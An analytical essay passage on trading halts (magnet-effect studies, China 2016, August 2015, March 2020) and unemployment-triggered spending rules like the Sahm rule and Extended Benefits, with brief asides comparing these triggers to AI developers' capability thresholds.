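The largest body of evidence against the magnet effect comes from Germany and Spain. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, studied 3,271 volatility interruptions between 2011 and 2015. Trading activity, volatility and aggressiveness (accepting worse prices in order to trade immediately) all gradually declined as the price neared the threshold. All three should have risen if traders had rushed. Before downward interruptions, the price even began to recover.

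Every episode in the sample ended in an interruption, so the bias in the coin example should have made an acceleration easier to find, which makes the opposite result hard to dismiss. But a single large order can set off an interruption if it would otherwise trade outside the permitted range. Traders then can't see the price approaching the threshold, so the absence of a rush is weak evidence of what they would do if they saw a halt coming.

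In March 2020, early in the pandemic, the American market-wide rule stopped trading for fifteen minutes on four days, and traders could see the halts coming. In *Circuit breakers and market quality*, the World Federation of Exchanges studied shares just inside and just outside the S&P 500 around those halts. Traders tended to trade less aggressively right before a halt. After trading resumed, selling pressure eased and returns became steadier.

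The Federation is the exchanges' own trade body, and its method cannot establish its claim that the halts helped. Comparing the market before and after a halt does not show what would have happened if trading had continued, since sellers might have run out anyway. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a comparison group and found more mixed effects. Volatility and trading costs rose immediately after the market reopened, although people also bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. These results cover only what happened after the halts, so they neither support nor contradict the finding that traders held back beforehand.

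Dong, Chen and colleagues, in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, examined nine halts in six countries that same month. Price movements accelerated substantially before the halts, but in most cases trading volume fell. This can happen if buyers withdraw. If 100 people are selling and 100 are buying, and half of the buyers leave, fewer shares change hands, but the price falls faster because each seller has to accept a lower offer. A researcher who measures trading activity would then report no magnet effect, while one who measures the price would report a strong one. The cancelled offers in New York in 1997 also fit this explanation.

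Data from China show another way the choice of measure can decide the answer. In January 2016 Chinese regulators introduced market-wide halts at moves of 5 and 7 percent, and withdrew them after four trading days. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, compared index futures on those four days with the ten trading days before. As the index approached the threshold, neither the chance of a further fall nor ordinary volatility increased, so by those measures there was no magnet effect.

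The researchers then looked for price jumps, meaning sudden moves too large for recent volatility to explain. They found jumps in 10 of 624 minutes while the rule was in force (1.60 percent) and in 13 of 2,700 minutes before it (0.48 percent). The average jump was also more than twice as large under the rule. Jumps became more likely as the index neared the threshold, which had not happened in the earlier period. Trading volume rose near the threshold while the supply of standing orders hardly changed, so hurried trading seems to have mattered more here than a withdrawal of offers. Ten jumps over four turbulent days are very little data for estimating how distance from the threshold affects jumps.

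### Laboratory markets

Laboratory researchers can compare markets that differ only in whether they have a halt, which the field studies could not do. Ackert, Church and Jayaraman ran nine sessions with eight traders each for *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers* (1999; journal version 2001). The traders, nearly all master's students, traded certificates that paid uncertain dividends and earned about $30 each on average. Each session had eighteen trading periods of up to three minutes. In a third of the periods, two of the eight traders had inside information about the dividends.

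In three sessions, a large price move could close the market for the rest of the period. In three others it could stop trading for thirty seconds, and in the last three nothing interrupted trading. If the price moved between 5 and 10 percent from its reference value, the experimenters drew a card that gave a 50 percent chance of a halt. From 10 percent upwards, the chance was 90 percent.

Traders hurried when they faced a closure. Trades occurred about every 23 seconds while these markets were open, compared with about every 32 seconds in markets with short halts or no halts. One participant who faced closures "tried to get that first trade in ASAP". Nobody in the sessions with thirty-second halts reported trading earlier because of them, and several welcomed the time to think.

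Part of the difference could be an artefact. Markets with closures were open for only 88 of 180 seconds on average, and if traders are busier early in a period anyway, cutting off the quieter end raises the average rate. The researchers still reached the same conclusion when they counted only the trades before the first interruption, which makes the comparison with short halts fairer. The difference between the groups was significant only in periods with inside information, when waiting was presumably riskiest.

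Hurrying did not make prices noticeably less accurate. They differed from the certificates' expected value by about the same amount in all three kinds of market, and traders' profits did not differ significantly. Ackert and colleagues measured trading speed over the whole period, so the experiment supports the idea that traders act early but does not show a price accelerating towards its threshold.

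Magnani and Munro (2018), in *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers*, designed an experiment around fear of a run. They divided 80 students into groups of four and gave each student one share, which could be sold at any moment. If a round ended well, each unsold share paid 20 points. If it ended badly, everyone who still held a share had to sell. The first share sold, whether early or at the end, brought 8 points, the second 6, the third 4 and the last 2. Good and bad endings were equally likely, so if all four students held their shares, each could expect 12.5 points, while if all four sold early, they would average 5. But a student who expected the others to sell had a reason to sell before they did.

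Rounds lasted about half a minute on average, and every four seconds the students saw a public signal about how the round would end. In some sessions the market froze for ten seconds if two students tried to sell within three seconds of each other. The signals kept arriving during the freeze. Magnani and Munro ran the experiment with signals that were right 67.5 percent of the time and with signals that were right only 53 percent.

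The possibility of a freeze brought the first sale forward by about three seconds when signals were poor, but made no significant difference when they were good. The evidence for the earlier sales is thin, because the estimated difference between the two settings is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). The students also sold at similar odds of a bad ending whether or not the market could freeze. In all the treatments they tended to sell too soon, often when a bad ending was only slightly more likely than not.

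The freeze itself helped when people learned something during it. With good signals, it raised the group's earnings, as a share of the maximum possible, by 6.7 percentage points. With poor signals, it lowered them by 5.6 points. This loss shrank to 2.4 points in the second half of the rounds and was no longer statistically significant, so inexperience may explain part of the loss.

### Why the studies disagree

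Differences in the rules cannot explain all of the disagreement. Of the nine studies of Chinese markets in Sifat and Mohamad's list, four found a magnet effect and five did not. Coarse data do not explain it either. Sifat and Mohamad consider daily prices unsuitable for detecting a rush that may last minutes, but 7 of the 12 studies with daily data found the effect, as did 14 of the 21 with finer data. The statistical method and the choice of what to measure must also matter.

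The halts do differ in ways that could affect behaviour, as the table shows for the main field studies.

| Study | Market | How long traders are blocked | Reference price | Magnet effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Taiwan, 1998–99 | until the price moves back or the day ends | previous close | yes, mainly upwards |
| Du and colleagues | Korea, 1998–99 | until the price moves back or the day ends | previous close | yes |
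| Goldstein and Kavajecz | New York, 1997 | 30 minutes | previous close | some signs |
| Jian and colleagues | China, 2016 | 15 minutes, then the rest of the day | previous close | in price jumps only |
| World Federation of Exchanges | United States, 2020 | 15 minutes | previous close | no |
| Clapham | Germany and Spain, 2011–15 | a few minutes | latest trade or auction | no |

The length of the halt looks like the best explanation. The clearest effects come from markets where a trader may be unable to sell until the next day, and Ackert and colleagues found the same contrast between short and long halts when they varied the length in the laboratory. A trader who needs cash by the evening can wait out a four-minute halt, but not one that lasts until the next day.

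There are exceptions. Sifat and Mohamad list one study that found a magnet effect in large London shares, where interruptions last about five minutes, and another that found it on the American exchange Nasdaq, where single-share pauses are equally short. Yet Brogaard and Roshak, who compared the 2,000 largest American shares before and after such pauses began in 2010, found that traders held back near the threshold. In Magnani and Munro's experiment with poor signals, a ten-second halt was enough to hasten sales, though each round lasted only half a minute.

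A halt also matters less if traders can trade elsewhere. Three of the five futures studies in the list found no effect, and Sifat and Mohamad point out that futures usually have close substitutes. European shares trade on several venues, and Clapham, Gomber and Panz (2017), in *Coordination of Circuit Breakers?*, examined 2,337 German trading interruptions during which other venues stayed open. They concluded that exchanges did not need to coordinate their halts, because traders' behaviour already linked the markets.

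The reference price determines whether traders have a fixed target. An Asian daily limit stays at the same price all day, so everyone can see the share price approaching it. An American price band moves with the share's recent average price. A share that falls by 1 percent every five minutes is down more than 11 percent after an hour and would have hit a 10 percent daily limit, but it would never have come close to a band 5 percent below its average over the last five minutes. Only a sudden fall would reach that band, which leaves little time for a rush to develop.

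This could explain why Clapham found no effect, but so could the shortness of the interruptions, because exchanges with short interruptions tend to use moving references and those with long restrictions tend to use fixed ones. The American market-wide halts help separate these explanations because they are short but have a fixed reference. The weak signs of a rush in 1997 and the restraint in 2020 suggest that a fixed threshold does not produce a strong rush by itself. But Chen and colleagues, whose model of indebted investors predicts a rush, found that volatility accelerated near the same thresholds in American futures data.

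The case for keeping thresholds uncertain is weaker in these data than in theory. Clapham's sample included both published and secret thresholds, and activity slowed near both. Because there was no magnet effect near either kind, the sample cannot show whether secrecy reduces one. In Ackert and colleagues' experiment, traders could not know exactly when a card would stop the market, and those who faced a closure still hurried. No session had a closure rule with a fixed threshold, so the experiment cannot show whether the uncertainty made the rush smaller.

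Different types of traders may also respond differently. In Taiwanese transaction data, the magnet effect appeared when individual investors dominated trading but not when institutions did. *Can Price Limits Help When the Price is Falling?*, a study of Shanghai shares, attributed its results near the lower limit partly to panic selling by individuals. But *Catching a falling knife*, an analysis by the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, found that large investment banks sold heavily during sharp falls and contributed most to the decline, while high-frequency trading firms, which trade by computer at great speed, bought shares. In Clapham's European data, trading slowed near the threshold whether high-frequency firms were more or less active.

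## Market halts in China in 2016 and the United States in 2015 and 2020

A trading halt can go wrong even if traders don't rush to trade before it begins. For example, it may be based on an out-of-date index, or end before buyers and sellers can agree on a price. Three episodes tested these parts of the design and can show how a trigger fails in use and how people repair it. Like the studies of traders, they cannot show how a developer would behave when it tests its own model and pays for the response, because the exchanges that applied the rules did not own the falling shares.

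### China: two thresholds close together

China's market-wide rule first applied on Monday 4 January 2016. A 5 percent move in the CSI 300, an index of large mainland companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the day.

The index was down 5 percent by 1:13 that afternoon. After the restart, it took about seven minutes to fall the remaining 2 percentage points, according to Astro Awani's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets*. Trading surged, peaking in the final minute before the closure. On Thursday the whole trading day lasted 14 minutes, as Quartz reported in *It took only 14 trading minutes to break China's stock market today*, and the German broadcaster DW put the time between the restart and the closure at one minute. The regulator suspended the rule that night. Its spokesman said the rule's negative effect had "outweighed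 its positive effect", according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

Because the two thresholds were close together, the first halt served as a warning of the second. When trading resumed, anyone still holding shares had the usual reason to sell before a halt, but now a further fall of only 2 percentage points would close the market until the next day. The 15-minute pause was meant to calm people, but it also gave them time to work this out and prepare their orders.

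American exchanges had already had this problem on 27 October 1997. Trading resumed at 3:06 p.m. after the first halt, and within 24 minutes the Dow had fallen far enough to close the market for the day. The two thresholds were falls of about 4.5 and 7 percent, almost the same as China's. The prevailing view afterwards was that they were too low and too close together, and that the prospect of a closure may have added to the selling. This account comes from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), which the American exchanges wrote with advice from investment and trading firms.

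Wider spacing between thresholds makes one halt less likely to lead straight to the next, but it does not make the first halt rarer. South Korea's thresholds are falls of 8, 15 and 20 percent, and the fall must last for more than a minute before trading stops, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The halt on 29 July 2026 was still the eighth of the year, according to The Korea Times's *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Silva's *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (2026) describes another on 15 October.

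The Chinese market had other reasons to fall. Xie and Yiu (2016) reported in *Black debut as China markets suspend business after 7 per cent fall* that economic data were poor and that a ban on share sales by major shareholders was due to end that Friday. This news might explain a 7 percent fall over a day, but it less convincingly explains a fall of 2 percentage points in one minute. However, sell orders that built up during the halt could have caused that drop even without a second threshold.

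### August 2015: halted shares and mispriced funds

On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted trading in individual securities 1,278 times. Of these halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. Trading firms keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket. If the fund costs 98 and its shares are worth 100, they buy the fund and sell the shares until the gap closes. To do this, they must know what the shares are worth and be able to trade them.

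On the morning of August 24, 2015, futures on the S&P 500 hit a 5 percent limit and stopped trading five minutes before the stock market opened. The New York Stock Exchange opened many stocks late because staff handled part of the process by hand. By 9:35 it had opened trading in only 38 percent of the S&P 500 stocks listed there. These figures come from a research note by SEC staff, summarized in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

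The unopened shares traded on other exchanges, but firms had less reliable prices than usual, so they could not easily tell whether a fund 20 percent below its last close was a bargain. The volume of orders close to the current price fell by more than 90 percent in exchange-traded products. Heavy selling then pushed some funds far below the value of their holdings, which set off more halts. Once a fund was halted, firms could not use it to price similar funds or to offset the risk of buying them.

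Missing prices were only part of the problem, since a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly even though all Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, examined 926 funds, 231 of which halted at least once. The quarter of funds with the largest jumps in trading were 7 times more likely to halt than the quarter with the smallest. Those with the largest withdrawals of orders were 5 times more likely to halt than those with the smallest, again comparing the top and bottom quarters. The funds that most closely followed the S&P 500 were 21 times more likely to halt than those that followed it least, perhaps because investors who wanted to leave the whole market quickly sold them first.

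Meanwhile, the market-wide halt was not triggered because the published S&P 500 fell only 5.2 percent, short of the 7 percent threshold. The index still used Friday's closing price for any New York share that had not yet opened on its home exchange. Based on current prices from all exchanges, the same basket of shares was down about 8 percent. The threshold was a public number and nobody had tried to manipulate it, but the trigger still missed a crossing because it relied on one source of data. A halt might not have helped, since the largest fund tracking the index was back above its opening price by 9:40.

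The company that calculates the index later switched to prices from all exchanges. The switch probably mattered on 16 March 2020, when the index crossed the 7 percent threshold one second after the market opened. Most of the stocks in the index had not yet started trading on their home exchanges, so the old method would have used the previous trading day's prices for them.

### How to restart trading

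Many of the securities halted in August 2015 soon halted again, partly because a rule on NYSE Arca, the exchange where many funds are listed, kept reopening prices within a narrow range. SEC staff concluded that the rule slowed the funds' recovery and may have prolonged the delays, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible For August ETF Rout, SEC Says*.

Suppose a fund is worth 90 but panic selling has pushed its price down to 70, and each reopening can raise the price by at most 5 percent. The first reopening cannot go above 73.50, and at that price there are many more buyers than sellers. The price needs six reopenings to get back to 90, which takes half an hour at five minutes each. During that time, investors can see that the price is too low but cannot correct it.

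Restarting trading too early is also a problem. Other exchanges could resume trading a security if its home exchange had not reopened it after ten minutes. In *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*, one fund trader told InvestmentNews that five minutes had been too short for the underlying markets to stabilise.

In January 2017 the SEC approved a new restart rule (Federal Register, *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment*, 2017). Other exchanges must now wait to resume trading a security until its home exchange has reopened it, unless a technical failure prevents the home exchange from doing so. The exchanges also agreed on common procedures for extending a halt when buyers and sellers cannot agree within a set price range, as NYSE's *ETF Fact Sheet Amendment 12* explains. A halt now ends when buyers and sellers agree on a price, even if that takes longer than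 planned. But traders no longer know the maximum length of a halt, and fear of a long one may encourage them to sell early.

There is some evidence that the new procedure works. During the market-wide halts of March 2020, two exchanges used it to reopen their funds, while Nasdaq did not yet use it. The MWCB Working Group found that funds on the two exchanges were less likely than Nasdaq's to halt again within 5 or 30 minutes. The exchanges list different funds, which might explain some of the difference.

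London's restart rule also guards against manipulation. After a five-minute suspension, an auction sets the new price, and the exchange publishes the likely result while orders come in. A trader could move that price with a large false order and cancel it just before the auction ends. The exchange discourages this by adding a random delay of up to 30 seconds, according to the Bank of England study *The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers* (Brugler, Linton and colleagues, 2018).

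### Four halts in March 2020

The four market-wide halts of March 2020 came within eight trading days, all at the 7 percent threshold. The table shows how the S&P 500 moved after each one, with all falls measured from the previous day's close.

| Date | Time of halt | After the restart | Lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | recovered to 5.5% down, then fell | 8.0% down | 7.6% down |
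| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | recovered slightly, then fell | 9.6% down | 9.5% down |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | opened lower, recovered, fell again late in the day | 12.2% down | 12.0% down |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | fell further, then rallied | 9.8% down | 5.2% down |

Bad news had pushed S&P 500 futures to their 5 percent limit overnight before the first three halts. On 18 March the market rose at first, began to fall at about 10:45 and took more than two hours to reach the threshold.

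The wide gap between thresholds seems to have mattered. If the second threshold had closed the market after a 9 percent fall, 2 points beyond the first as in China, the market would have closed early on three of the four days, assuming prices had taken the same path. On 18 March, trading would have stopped with the market down 9 percent, but it actually ended the day down 5.2 percent.

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. It recommended keeping the thresholds and the 15-minute length. It found no evidence of a magnet effect, partly because prices kept falling after the halts and settled at levels unrelated to 7 or 13 percent. But prices after a halt show little about whether there was a rush before it, and on three of the days the market had traded for less than six minutes before the halt. Kodres,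 looking at the same halts, thought that prices had accelerated towards the threshold.

The group's summary is also more favourable than its data. In the body of the report, the group found that volatility after the halts settled at about the level of other turbulent days that spring, and that it fell close to January's low level only for funds. In the conclusions, the group wrote that volatility in general returned to levels similar to January's. The exchanges were reviewing their own rule, but they published enough detail for a reader to notice the discrepancy.

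The review did improve coordination between markets. Futures could not fall more than 5 percent overnight, so their prices could not show traders whether shares were likely to open down 7 percent, which would trigger a halt. The futures exchange widened its limit to 7 percent in October 2020. It also began reopening futures five minutes before shares, so that stock traders would have a current price. During the March halts, its staff had listened for news of each halt on a conference call and then stopped futures trading manually. This took about a minute each time, and some 4,400 contracts changed hands in those minutes.

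### What halts do to other markets

These episodes cannot show what the halts caused, because nobody can observe the same days without the halts. China's rule took effect at the same time as bad economic news. In August 2015, late openings, heavy selling and halts happened within minutes of one another. Between the halts of March 2020, the Federal Reserve cut interest rates almost to zero and announced emergency lending.

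*Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) studied halts in a sample of 10,000 securities for ESMA, the European markets regulator. Volatility was significantly lower after a halt, although the gap between buying and selling prices widened. At least some of the fall in volatility would probably have happened without the halt, because unusually high volatility tends to fade, so simple comparisons can mislead even in a large sample.

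Comparing halted shares with shares that almost halted can create the opposite bias. A share counts as a near miss only if its price stays within the limit after approaching it, so the near misses will look calmer. Brugler and colleagues demonstrated this with an imaginary 7 percent limit that stopped no trading. Shares that crossed it were much more volatile afterwards than the near misses, and a researcher who thought the limit was real would have attributed the difference to the halt.

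The paper avoided the problem by examining all the other shares. It compared the 15 minutes after 169 halts in London in July and August 2011 with the 15 minutes after 135 near misses at similar times and dates. Volatility in the other shares was about 7 percent lower after a halt than after a near miss, and the gap between buying and selling prices was about 1 percent smaller. The paper describes the volatility effect as half a standard deviation, but this divides a change in logarithms by the standard deviation of the original figures. On a consistent scale, the effect is about a seventh of a standard deviation.

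A halt in one share may therefore calm others, at least when the problem is specific to that company. The London data don't include a market-wide panic as severe as the one in August 2015. When all shares are falling for the same reason, each halt removes information that traders need to price the others. An American study that Brugler and colleagues cite found that halts led to large price moves in other shares, though it covered only 54 halts.

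Venues trading the same share seem to coordinate without being required to. Guillaumie and colleagues found that when the main European exchange halted a share, trading nearly stopped on other venues even though they stayed open, because investors were waiting for the main exchange to set a price. This supports the earlier German finding that exchanges need not coordinate their halts formally, but this informal coordination depends on the main exchange producing a price soon, which New York failed to do in August 2015.

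### Revising the rules after use

American exchanges have repeatedly changed their market-wide thresholds in response to the latest failure. After the false alarm of 1997, they raised the first threshold to 10 percent. On 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9 percent and rebounded within minutes without triggering a halt, so the exchanges lowered the threshold to 7 percent. In 2016, an advisory committee's panel, worried by events in China, suggested going back to 10 percent. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group rejected that suggestion after the halts of 2020.

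The exchanges cannot make such changes alone. For the 2017 restart rule, they filed a proposal, and the SEC published it for comment and then had to find that it served the public interest. The SEC approved the rule 17 months after the failure it addressed. Anthropic's board can approve new thresholds faster, but no outsider has to agree that a change fixes a problem.

Regular reporting makes it easier to judge whether a threshold needs to change. The exchanges publish an annual review of the price bands on individual securities. Trading in a security halts only if its price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds. In 2025 prices reached the edge 97,195 times but only 10,763 halts followed, according to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). The 15-second wait prevented about nine in ten possible halts, and the committee saw no need to change the bands.

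## Spending rules triggered by unemployment statistics

Governments that tie spending to the unemployment rate have far fewer cases to learn from than American exchanges, which had more than ten thousand trading halts in 2025 from which to judge their price bands. The United States has had only nine recessions since 1960. But the spending triggers use published statistics, and the records show when each one fired and how legislators responded. This evidence can show how a precisely written trigger works when data are noisy and legislators change their minds, but not how a developer would report its own test scores, because the governments that spend the money have little control over the unemployment figures.

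### Starting support by rule

Congress usually decides how to help households after a recession has begun. In 2008 it acted quickly, enacting payments on 13 February, but the money arrived between May and July. The tax authority estimated that it needed 60 days to program its systems, and it could not send payments at the peak of the tax season. Help can also end too soon. A payroll tax cut from the same slump expired in early 2013, when unemployment was still 2.7 percentage points above its pre-recession level.

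Claudia Sahm's *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, a chapter she published in 2019 while working at the Federal Reserve, proposes setting the terms of stimulus payments in advance. Payments worth 0.7 percent of national output would go out once an unemployment trigger fired. Legislators could debate the amount in calm years, and officials could prepare the systems. The proposal mainly addresses delay, since politicians are often glad to send out money in a recession.

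Sahm's trigger, now known as the Sahm rule, fires when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest value of the previous twelve months. Suppose that lowest value is 4.0 percent. If the next three monthly rates are 4.3, 4.4 and 4.6, they average 4.43 and the trigger does not fire. If the fourth is 4.7, the average of the latest three is 4.57 and it fires. A single month at 4.8 after two at 4.0 would give an average of only 4.27, so one odd survey result is unlikely to set off the trigger.

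The rule measures a change in the unemployment rate because the normal rate drifts. Official estimates of the unemployment rate in a healthy American economy fell from 6.2 percent in 1978 to 4.6 percent in 2019. A fixed threshold of 6 percent would have triggered spending almost constantly around 1978 and very late in a downturn around 2019.

In April 2008 the three-month average unemployment rate was 5.0 percent, 0.50 percentage points above its low of a year earlier, so the trigger would have fired four months after the recession began. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024), the rule fired by the fourth month of every recession since 1960. It also fired in December 1959 and October 1969, some months before recessions began, and in November 1976, when no recession followed. Sahm's chapter mentions only the 1959 case as a false alarm. The Service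 adds that no theory explains why half a point should be the right threshold, which is based on a pattern in a small sample.

### The false alarm of 2024

The rule was triggered again in July 2024, when unemployment reached 4.3 percent and the three-month average stood 0.53 points above its low. Days earlier, when the reading was 0.43, Sahm had warned that immigration and the after-effects of the pandemic were probably inflating it (Fortune, 2024). On the day the rule was triggered, she said she was not concerned that the economy was then in recession (Daniel, 2024, *This recession indicator is flashing red*).

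Her explanation, which Fortune (2024) also reported, was that unemployment can rise either because employers are cutting jobs or because more people have started looking for work than employers can hire at once. The second kind of rise fades as hiring catches up, but the rule uses only the overall rate, so it is triggered in either case. The Congressional Research Service's figures only partly support her explanation. New and returning job seekers accounted for about a third of the past year's increase in unemployment, and people who had lost jobs for almost two-thirds. But employment was still growing, and layoffs were lower than before the pandemic.

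Rounding may have made the difference too. In a note to investors, *On the July Jobs Report*, Luskin (2024) pointed out that the rule fired on the published monthly rates, which are rounded to one decimal place, but would not have fired on the unrounded ones. Rounding can shift each monthly rate by up to 0.05 points, so it can shift the gap between two averages by up to 0.1. A reading of 0.53 could therefore reflect a true gap as low as 0.43.

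No recession followed. Unemployment rose gradually to 4.5 percent in November 2025 and was back at 4.0 percent a year later, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). As of April 2026, the committee of economists that dates American recessions had declared none for 2024 or 2025, as DatasetIQ's *The Sahm Rule Explained* notes. The false alarm cost the government nothing because Congress had never adopted Sahm's payments, which would have totaled about $200 billion.

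Sahm was right to discount her own rule's warning, and she had given her reasons before the rule triggered. A developer that discounted a warning from its own trigger would be harder to believe if it had money at stake. Sahm's chapter includes a compromise in which the trigger would only prompt Congress to vote on payments that Congress had already designed. That vote could have stopped the payments in 2024, but it would also bring back some of the delay the rule was meant to remove.

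A different trigger variable might also help. The Richmond Fed's *Scavette-O'Trakoun-Sahm-style (SOS) Recession Indicator* uses weekly claims for unemployment benefits instead of a household survey, and it identified the last seven recessions. People looking for their first job generally cannot claim benefits, so a surge of new job seekers should affect this indicator less. But the advocacy group Employ America points out that designers usually tune such rules to avoid false alarms, so some risk of recession remains even when a rule has not been triggered. An untriggered rule is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially for a government that hopes to prevent a recession rather than respond to one.

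### Switching the response off

The United States has a working trigger of this kind in its Extended Benefits programme, which dates from 1970. Most states pay unemployment benefits for 26 weeks, and the programme adds up to 13 more when unemployment is both high and rising. Under the mandatory test, the *insured unemployment rate*, which counts only people collecting benefits, must average at least 5 percent over 13 weeks. That average must also be at least 120 percent of the average for the same period in the two previous years.

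States can adopt a second test based on the ordinary unemployment rate. The rate must average at least 6.5 percent over three months, and that average must be at least 110 percent of the rate in the same months of either of the two previous years. If the average reaches 8 percent and meets the same comparison, the extra weeks of benefits rise from 13 to 20.

The comparison with earlier years is called the *look-back*. It stops a state whose unemployment is always high from paying extended benefits permanently, but it also cuts benefits off in a long slump. The table applies the optional test to a hypothetical state where unemployment had been 5 percent for years before the slump.

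| Year | Unemployment rate | Two-year look-back | Three-year look-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | off | off |
| 2 | 9.0% | on | on |
| 3 | 9.5% | on | on |
| 4 | 9.5% | off | on |
| 5 | 9.0% | off | off |

In year 3 the state qualifies because 9.5 percent is far more than 110 percent of the rate in year 1. In year 4 the comparison no longer includes year 1, when unemployment was low. The state would now need a rate of 9.9 percent, 110 percent of the rate in year 2, so benefits stop even though unemployment is higher than when they started.

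American states were approaching this point in late 2010. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Extended Benefits Program* (2010), a letter to state agencies, warned that many would lose the extra weeks of benefits by early spring. Congress had just passed a law that let states look back three years instead of two. Each state had to amend its own law before its extended benefits switched off, because they would then have to stay off for at least 13 weeks. As the table shows, the longer look-back only postpones the problem.

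Another weakness of the mandatory test is that the insured rate can fall in a long slump without anyone finding a job, because people who use up their regular benefits are no longer counted. Since 1982 the rate has also left out people receiving extended benefits.

Sahm's proposal measures recovery against a fixed starting point. If unemployment rises by at least 2 points in the first year, payments continue annually and shrink after the peak. If unemployment was 5 percent before the recession and peaked at 10 percent, the government would pay two-thirds of the first-year amount once the rate fell to 9 percent, one-third at 8 percent and nothing at 7 percent. Payments start at the full amount but end gradually, and they would continue for as long as unemployment stayed at 10 percent.

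A capability threshold can have the same flaw as the look-back if its baseline moves. Anthropic's 2025 policy avoided this by comparing its models with the online resources of 2023. If it had compared each model with the help available the year before, including earlier models, a series of modest improvements might never have counted as significant help.

### What errors in the data do to a threshold

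State unemployment rates are estimates that statisticians later revise. *The Macro Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions* (Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Karabarbounis, 2019) uses the errors in the initial estimates to study whether longer benefits raise unemployment. The effect is hard to measure directly because high unemployment also triggers longer benefits.

Suppose two states both have a true unemployment rate of 6.3 percent, but the initially published figure is 6.3 in one and 6.6 in the other. If both meet the look-back condition, the state with the 6.6 figure extends benefits by mistake and the other does not. Their economies are alike, so if unemployment then rises more in the state that extended benefits, the longer benefits are the likely cause. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues separated the part of each extension that came from such errors from the part that reflected real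 conditions. In a 2016 draft quoted by the Minneapolis Fed, they concluded that extending benefits "has only a limited influence on macroeconomic outcomes."

*Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations* (Acosta, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) objects that the errors in the initial unemployment figures are short-lived and may not be random. Statisticians smooth the revised figures, so if a state's unemployment falls next year, they tend to revise this year's figure down as well. The state then appears to have extended benefits by mistake just before its economy improved, which makes the extension look less harmful than it was.

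Acosta and colleagues instead compared states that had adopted an optional test for extending benefits with states that met the same test but had not adopted it. Thirteen extra weeks of benefits raised unemployment by 0.28 percentage points where benefits would otherwise have lasted less than 60 weeks. Where benefits already lasted longer, the effect was close to zero, because few people stay on benefits that long. Many states were paying benefits for 81 to 99 weeks at the peak of the slump after 2008, which helps explain why studies of that period found so little effect. The economic side effects of a false alarm therefore depend on how long benefits already last.

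These mistakes happen because a step response turns a small error into a large one. An error of 0.3 points makes no difference in a state with 10 percent unemployment, but at 6.3 percent it adds 13 weeks of benefits. The 13-week minimum keeps benefits from switching on and off repeatedly near the threshold, but it also lets one wrong figure affect benefits for a whole quarter. If benefits instead grew by one week for every tenth of a point above 6 percent, the same error would add three weeks.

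Errors can also delay a trigger. Sahm found that her rule is generally triggered a few months later on the figures available at the time than on fully revised ones. A rule must therefore specify which version of the data counts, and Extended Benefits uses the figures available at the time. Unemployment figures can be revised in either direction, but later testing of an AI model can only raise the best score anyone has obtained from it. A developer's first test is therefore more likely to miss a threshold crossing than to indicate one falsely.

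A trigger needs a default for when data are missing, like the presumption in Anthropic's 2025 policy that a model had crossed the threshold. The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not collect unemployment data for October 2025 because the federal government had shut down, and Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* is blank for that month.

### Who takes the reading and who changes the rule

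The unemployment rate itself would be difficult to manipulate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it from a household survey, and the result is not controlled by the states that pay benefits or the workers who receive them. In November 2026 about 6.9 million Americans were unemployed, 4.0 percent of the labour force. Moving the national rate by a tenth of a point would take roughly 170,000 people, so a worker cannot trigger longer benefits by resigning. States do calculate the insured rate from their own claims, but they would have to invent claimants to inflate it. Governments that report their own deficits can distort the figures much more easily.

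The Bureau's independence is not guaranteed. President Trump dismissed its commissioner in August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report. But outsiders can write a program to check how the published figures lead to a decision, which nobody could do for a threshold like "significantly help". Acosta and colleagues wrote one that uses each state's published figures and chosen tests to work out whether Extended Benefits should have been on. After they corrected mistakes in the official notices, it matched what happened in 99.96 percent of cases between 1976 and 2022, counting each state in each week as one case. Most of the mismatches seem to have come from states starting or stopping payments a week or two early or late.

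Politicians who cannot change the unemployment figures can still change the rule that uses them. Acosta and colleagues counted 202 changes to states' optional tests between 1981 and 2022, and 85 percent of them followed changes in federal funding. The federal government normally pays half the cost of Extended Benefits. When it offered to pay the full cost after 2008, use of the test based on ordinary unemployment spread from 11 states to all but 12. In 1994 Maine adopted that test for six weeks, explicitly to qualify for extra benefits as another federal programme was about to expire.

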